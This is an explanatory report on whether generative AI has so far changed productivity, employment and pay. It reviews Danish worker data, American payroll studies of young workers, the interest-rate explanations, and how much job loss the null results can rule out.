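Torsten Slok of Apollo is more sceptical and looks at profits as well. In February, Fortune reported his view that AI's effect was not visible in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. In October, according to Lichtenberg, he still saw no financial payoff outside Big Tech. Profits are a weak test, however, because if every translation agency can halve its costs with the same software, competition may force them to pass the whole gain on to customers.

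### Britain, Canada and the rest of Europe

Firms and workers in other rich countries can use the same AI tools. If those tools explained most of the increase in American productivity growth, growth should have risen there too.

An analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, summarised in Human Resources Director, found that the rise in productivity seen in the United States barely appears in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. He argues that the American increase comes largely from technology companies whose payrolls have stayed flat or shrunk, and that it began in 2022, when interest rates were rising and today's AI agents did not yet exist.

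Other countries are a poor control group for estimating AI's effect on US productivity. The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers and cloud computing companies, so it gets output from selling AI as well as from using it. European industry also faced much higher energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which could have hidden a productivity gain from AI. German executives expect a much smaller benefit from AI over the next three years than American executives do, perhaps because German firms use it less intensively.

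The comparison with Britain and the euro area makes it hard to believe that ordinary use of AI at work raised American productivity growth by a full percentage point, since some of that gain should have appeared there too. It is much weaker evidence against an effect of a few tenths of a point. If British workers saved half as much time as Americans and turned half of the saved time into output, AI would add about 0.1 points a year to British productivity growth, and economists would have little chance of detecting that in the national figures.

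## What employment statistics show so far

American employment figures show no general loss of jobs to AI. Employers have hired fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI can help with, but economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. In Denmark, researchers linked people's use of chatbots to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours up to the end of 2024. AI may still have reduced employment somewhat, because it saves such a small share of working time that national surveys could miss the effect even if employers had cut jobs to match all the time saved.

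### Why higher productivity need not cause layoffs

When translators work faster, their agency needs fewer hours for each page, but it may also get more orders because it can charge less. The demand elasticity measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises orders by about 5%. If prices fall in step with costs:

> change in employment ≈ (demand elasticity − 1) × productivity gain

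Suppose AI raises output per hour by 10% at an agency with 100 translators, and competition lowers the price of a page by about 10%. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients order 5% more pages and the agency needs about 95 translators. If it is 1.5, clients order 15% more pages and the agency needs about 105.

Prices usually fall by a smaller percentage than productivity rises, because wages are only part of a translation agency's costs. If wages make up 60% of costs, a 10% productivity gain lowers costs and prices by about 6%. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, orders then rise by only 9%, and the agency needs about 99 translators for every 100 it had before. Employment grows only if the elasticity is above 1.67.

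The formula applies to a single product. Clients who pay less for translations can spend more on other things, so employment may rise in other industries. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most economic models compare only the periods before and after such a shift, and leave out the months of unemployment and retraining in between. They report that on online freelancing platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%. Cheaper text evidently did not bring those freelancers enough new orders, probably in part because clients used chatbots themselves.

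A firm that needs fewer people can often avoid dismissals by not replacing those who leave. Figures in Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, imply that about 16% of workers in American industries such as finance, information and professional services left their jobs each year before ChatGPT. At that rate, a firm could cut its staff by 5% in about four months without dismissing anyone. This hurts the people it would otherwise have hired, many of whom are young.

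Most jobs also combine many tasks. If five analysts each save four hours a week, the firm gains 20 hours, or half a full-time job, but each analyst still has 36 hours of work. The firm can save a salary only by moving work between analysts, which is difficult if each knows different clients.

Firms may also postpone job cuts until a downturn. While sales are growing, they can use the time AI saves, and dismissals are expensive and bad for morale. When sales fall, they have to cut costs anyway and may find that the remaining staff can do the work with AI. Employment statistics could then show almost no effect for years, followed by job losses that look like those of an ordinary recession. The US economy has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, so this possibility remains untested.

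### Danish workers and their employers

The most detailed study of actual AI users is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. It covered 11 occupations chosen because chatbots should be especially useful in them: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, HR professionals, IT support specialists, journalists, lawyers, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Denmark's statistical office linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

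Denmark is a good place to look for early effects. Danes use chatbots about as much as Americans do, employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, and most workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year.

Most employers had accepted chatbots by then. About 43% encouraged their use and only 6% banned them. Encouragement went with much heavier use:

| Employer's approach | Workers who had used a chatbot at work | Daily users |
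| --- | --- | --- |
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation if their employer encouraged use, and 4% more if it did not, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing how users' and non-users' earnings and hours had changed since then. They found no effect on either, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

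The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the estimates for individual occupations are less precise. Among users, 97.7% also said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed in the same way as at other workplaces. Total hours differed by less than 2%, and hiring, departures and the share of young staff did not clearly differ. At the workplaces that encouraged chatbots, people who had worked there before ChatGPT's release did not lose hours either.

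Chatbots changed what people worked on. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% where employers did nothing. About a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure it followed the rules, and a quarter involved fitting AI into the organisation's work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of chatbots, mostly from pupils' use of AI. Work such as detecting AI-written homework takes up teachers' time without helping pupils learn more.

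These new tasks help explain why hours did not fall. 85% of users said they spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out, especially to become IT support specialists or office clerks. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them do jobs for which they lacked experience, or people who had just started a new job may have turned to chatbots because they had a lot to learn. Too few people switched for their gains to raise average earnings.

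The data end in 2024, when most users had chatbots that answered questions and few had agents that could complete long tasks, so they cannot show how employers have responded to the tools of 2025 and 2026. The comparison also misses any effect that users and non-users share. For example, if all Danish firms had hired fewer clerks because they expected AI to improve, firms with and without chatbots would look alike. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such effects were large, because the 11 occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings held steady at 20%.

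### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported the best-known sign that AI may be affecting jobs. They updated the study in August 2026 with data up to June. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had also risen by 10% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by 6%.

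The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers who already had such jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and the researchers found no similar decline where people mostly use it as a helper. They suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and courses, which is most of what new graduates offer, than knowledge gained through experience.

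A 19% employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations has little effect on national totals. This age group makes up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in those occupations when ChatGPT came out. The gap therefore amounts to at most about 1.1% of all jobs in the sample.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government records, which cover far more employers but list industries instead of occupations. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the fifth of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI, mainly because hiring dropped. The drop came immediately after the release of ChatGPT. That timing slightly weakens the AI explanation, because few firms were using generative AI in early 2023, but some may have hired less because they expected to need fewer junior workers.

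Job adverts also point to weaker demand for junior programmers. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The relative fall was larger than in related technical occupations.

### Interest rates, education and earlier trends

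The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 to cool the economy. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, questioned whether AI was behind young people's difficulties. They argue that the market for young workers began to worsen before ChatGPT was widely available, just as rates were rising, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). They also found that job adverts had started to fall faster in exposed occupations in 2022, before ChatGPT, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*.

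Swedish researchers writing in ProMarket similarly attribute the overall decline in Swedish job openings to monetary policy, but think that AI is changing who gets hired. They note that Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

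| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor guide to office work. But the gap also kept widening after rates began to fall, which is hard to explain with interest rates alone. Tucker, however, estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

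Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. Adjusting for all three factors leaves a gap of 8 points, which is not statistically significant. It is hard to know whether the adjusted or unadjusted gap is more accurate. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted gap is closer to the truth.

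Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it explains little, while Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring is much weaker after accounting for remote work.

Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was already changing before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, it had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, because office workers could work from home. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17 are due to AI or other causes.

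The ADP sample may also not represent the country well. It has a larger share of large firms than the economy as a whole, and it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. In the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2% from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13% in the ADP data. The two sources closely match for professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of over 20%. They differ most for education, health care and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of the difference. Even so, 19% is probably too high for the whole country.

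Humlum and Vestergaard compare Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not. Young people's share of employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of 8%, but it fell just as much where employers did not encourage chatbots. Allowing for the margin of error, encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

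This could still be consistent with an effect of AI. Firms may stop hiring juniors before they adopt AI, and many people at workplaces without any policy used chatbots anyway. Results also differ between studies of adopting firms. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites one study that found slower junior hiring within firms and another that found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level staff.

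AI probably accounts for only part of the American gap. In the ADP data, nearly two thirds of the current difference between the most and least exposed occupations had appeared by 2024, when generative AI assisted only about 4% of American work hours. Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed occupations lost ground similarly during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. The gap's widening since 2025 is easier to attribute to AI because AI use has grown while interest rates have fallen.

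### Pay

If employers need less of a skill, pay may fall before employment does. Azar and colleagues compared occupations within American office-based industries. Relative to its earlier path, median hourly pay in 2025 was 4.9% lower in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure than in those at the 10th. The study found no clear difference in employment. Workers in exposed occupations also moved directly to another employer much less often, which suggests they had fewer good offers.

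Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed jobs, so they may understate any decline in total pay.

The lack of an effect on earnings in Denmark does not contradict the findings of Azar and colleagues. Suppose AI makes it easier to write good adverts, so more people can do the work and pay in marketing falls by 5%. Marketing staff who use chatbots and those who don't would both earn 5% less. Comparing marketing with other occupations would show the fall, but comparing users with non-users within marketing would not. The American wage data also extend into 2025 and 2026. Still, exposed occupations' share of Danish earnings held steady, which suggests that no such fall had happened there by the end of 2024.

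### Unemployment and total employment

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, regularly tests whether employment has changed more in occupations exposed to AI. In its first report, partly reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), it found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was small and had begun before AI was in wide use. It found no relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. A year later, an analysis dated 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

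These tests can detect only large effects. Molly Kinder, a co-author of the first report, told Fortune (2025) that it could show whether the house was on fire but "can't pick up a stove fire in the kitchen". Much of the research on total employment uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. As Brookings explains, its sample is much smaller than ADP's, so it includes few people of any one age in any one group of occupations.

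Total employment is still growing. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the government raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). October's gain nearly equaled the revised total of 181,000 for all of 2025.

If AI is replacing entry-level work, new graduates should be among the first to suffer. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined new graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026, when many were looking for a first job. It had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

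The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. Since those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI is the main cause.

Unemployment figures can miss people who never started work. The Dallas Fed found that employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from university, rather than because of layoffs. A graduate who stays on for a master's degree because she sees no suitable vacancies does not count as unemployed.

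The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to less hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

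AI could account for a gap of 1.5 million jobs. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so saving 2.2% of their working time would equal the work of about 3.5 million people. The gap would appear if employers used less than half of that saving to leave jobs unfilled.

But the 1.5 million figure depends on the assumed trend. Less than half of it is an actual fall in employment since April 2023, and the rest is jobs that would have existed if growth had continued as before. Many companies hired unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, and may have needed fewer new staff afterwards for that reason alone. When white-collar employment began to fall, interest rates were rising and hardly anyone used AI at work. Comparing employment with a trend cannot separate the effects of AI from those of earlier hiring and interest rates. Finance chiefs, who should know why their firms left posts empty, reported that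 AI had not changed their firms' employment in 2025.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on the labour market are small and somewhat mixed so far. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come.

### What the null results can rule out

A null result is a finding of no statistically clear effect. It can mean that AI has eliminated almost no jobs, or that the data are too imprecise to show the losses. Meng and Chen tried to find out how many jobs AI could have eliminated without contradicting the null results.

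One benchmark for the employment data is an extreme case called full conversion, in which employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours workers save. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour in which they use AI. Under full conversion, an occupation where people use AI for 10% of their working time would therefore lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

Meng and Chen then used the Current Population Survey to reconstruct two earlier comparisons between occupations where AI use is common and occupations where it is rare. One follows the Budget Lab's method, and the other is based on a study by Bharat Chandar, a coauthor of the ADP study.

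| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | early 2022 to early 2026 | late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Employment in high-use occupations relative to the others | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
| Largest job loss the data allow, per unit of AI time | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Job loss under full conversion, per unit of AI time | 0.36 | 0.35 |

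Meng and Chen's figures imply that people in the high-use occupations in the Budget Lab comparison spend about 13 percentage points more of their working time with AI. If employers had turned all of the saved time into job cuts, employment would have fallen by 0.36% for each of those points, or about 4.7% in total. The confidence interval allows a relative fall of up to 5.0%, so the data cannot rule this out.

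The estimates do not suggest that employers turned the time saved by AI into job cuts. Both central estimates of the effect on employment are slightly positive, and the intervals also include increases of several per cent. Employers are unlikely to have turned all the saved time into job cuts, since most users in the Danish survey said they moved it to other tasks.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

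- **AI time rises in proportion to a usage score.** Meng and Chen have no direct measure of AI hours for each occupation, so they use a score based largely on the tasks people bring to Claude. If an occupation's score is twice as high, they assume that its workers spend twice as much time with AI. If the real difference in AI time is smaller, the data can rule out even less. If it is more than 10% larger, the Budget Lab comparison does rule out full conversion.
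- **Employers respond in the same way everywhere.** An hour saved by accountants leads to the same job loss as an hour saved by programmers.
- **The two groups would otherwise have grown equally fast.** Higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom could have affected them differently.
- **People who lose a job don't move into the comparison group.** If a programmer becomes a restaurant manager, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, and AI's effect looks larger than it is.
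- **The surveys cover similar people.** The time savings come from one survey and the employment figures from another.

Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results, which matters because 0.39 is so close to 0.36. When they allowed for pre-pandemic trends, for example, the limit for the Budget Lab comparison fell to between 0.37 and 0.39. An earlier calculation with fewer simulations had put the limit below 0.36 in one case, which would have reversed the conclusion. The safest conclusion is that the data are barely precise enough to detect full conversion and far too imprecise to detect a smaller effect.

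A third comparison, based on a large government survey of employers, is less precise. It can't rule out full conversion unless its margin of error shrinks by at least half.

Unemployment figures are even less informative, because people who lose a job do not stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen calculate that 45% of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month. At that rate, most people who lost a job to AI a year ago would no longer be counted as unemployed.

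The Danish results can rule out more, but only for some groups. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, and the results rule out changes of more than 2% in their hours, so they did not simply work 3% less. Because the survey selected only people who had jobs, job losses have to be measured at the workplace. Encouragement raised the share of staff who used chatbots by about 35 percentage points, so workplaces that encouraged chatbot use saved only about 1% more of their total hours than others. If they cut jobs by the same 1%, an estimate with a 2% margin of error could not detect it.

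The estimate for young workers is more precise. Meng and Chen calculate that if all the job losses had fallen on young workers, employers could have turned at most about 35% of the saved time into job cuts.

The same surveys would be more informative if AI use increased. If the difference in AI time between the Budget Lab's two groups doubled to 26 percentage points, and employers turned all of the saved time into job cuts, employment in the high-use occupations would fall by more than 9% relative to the others. The survey could detect a drop that large, but it still could not rule out that employers had done this with half of the saved time.
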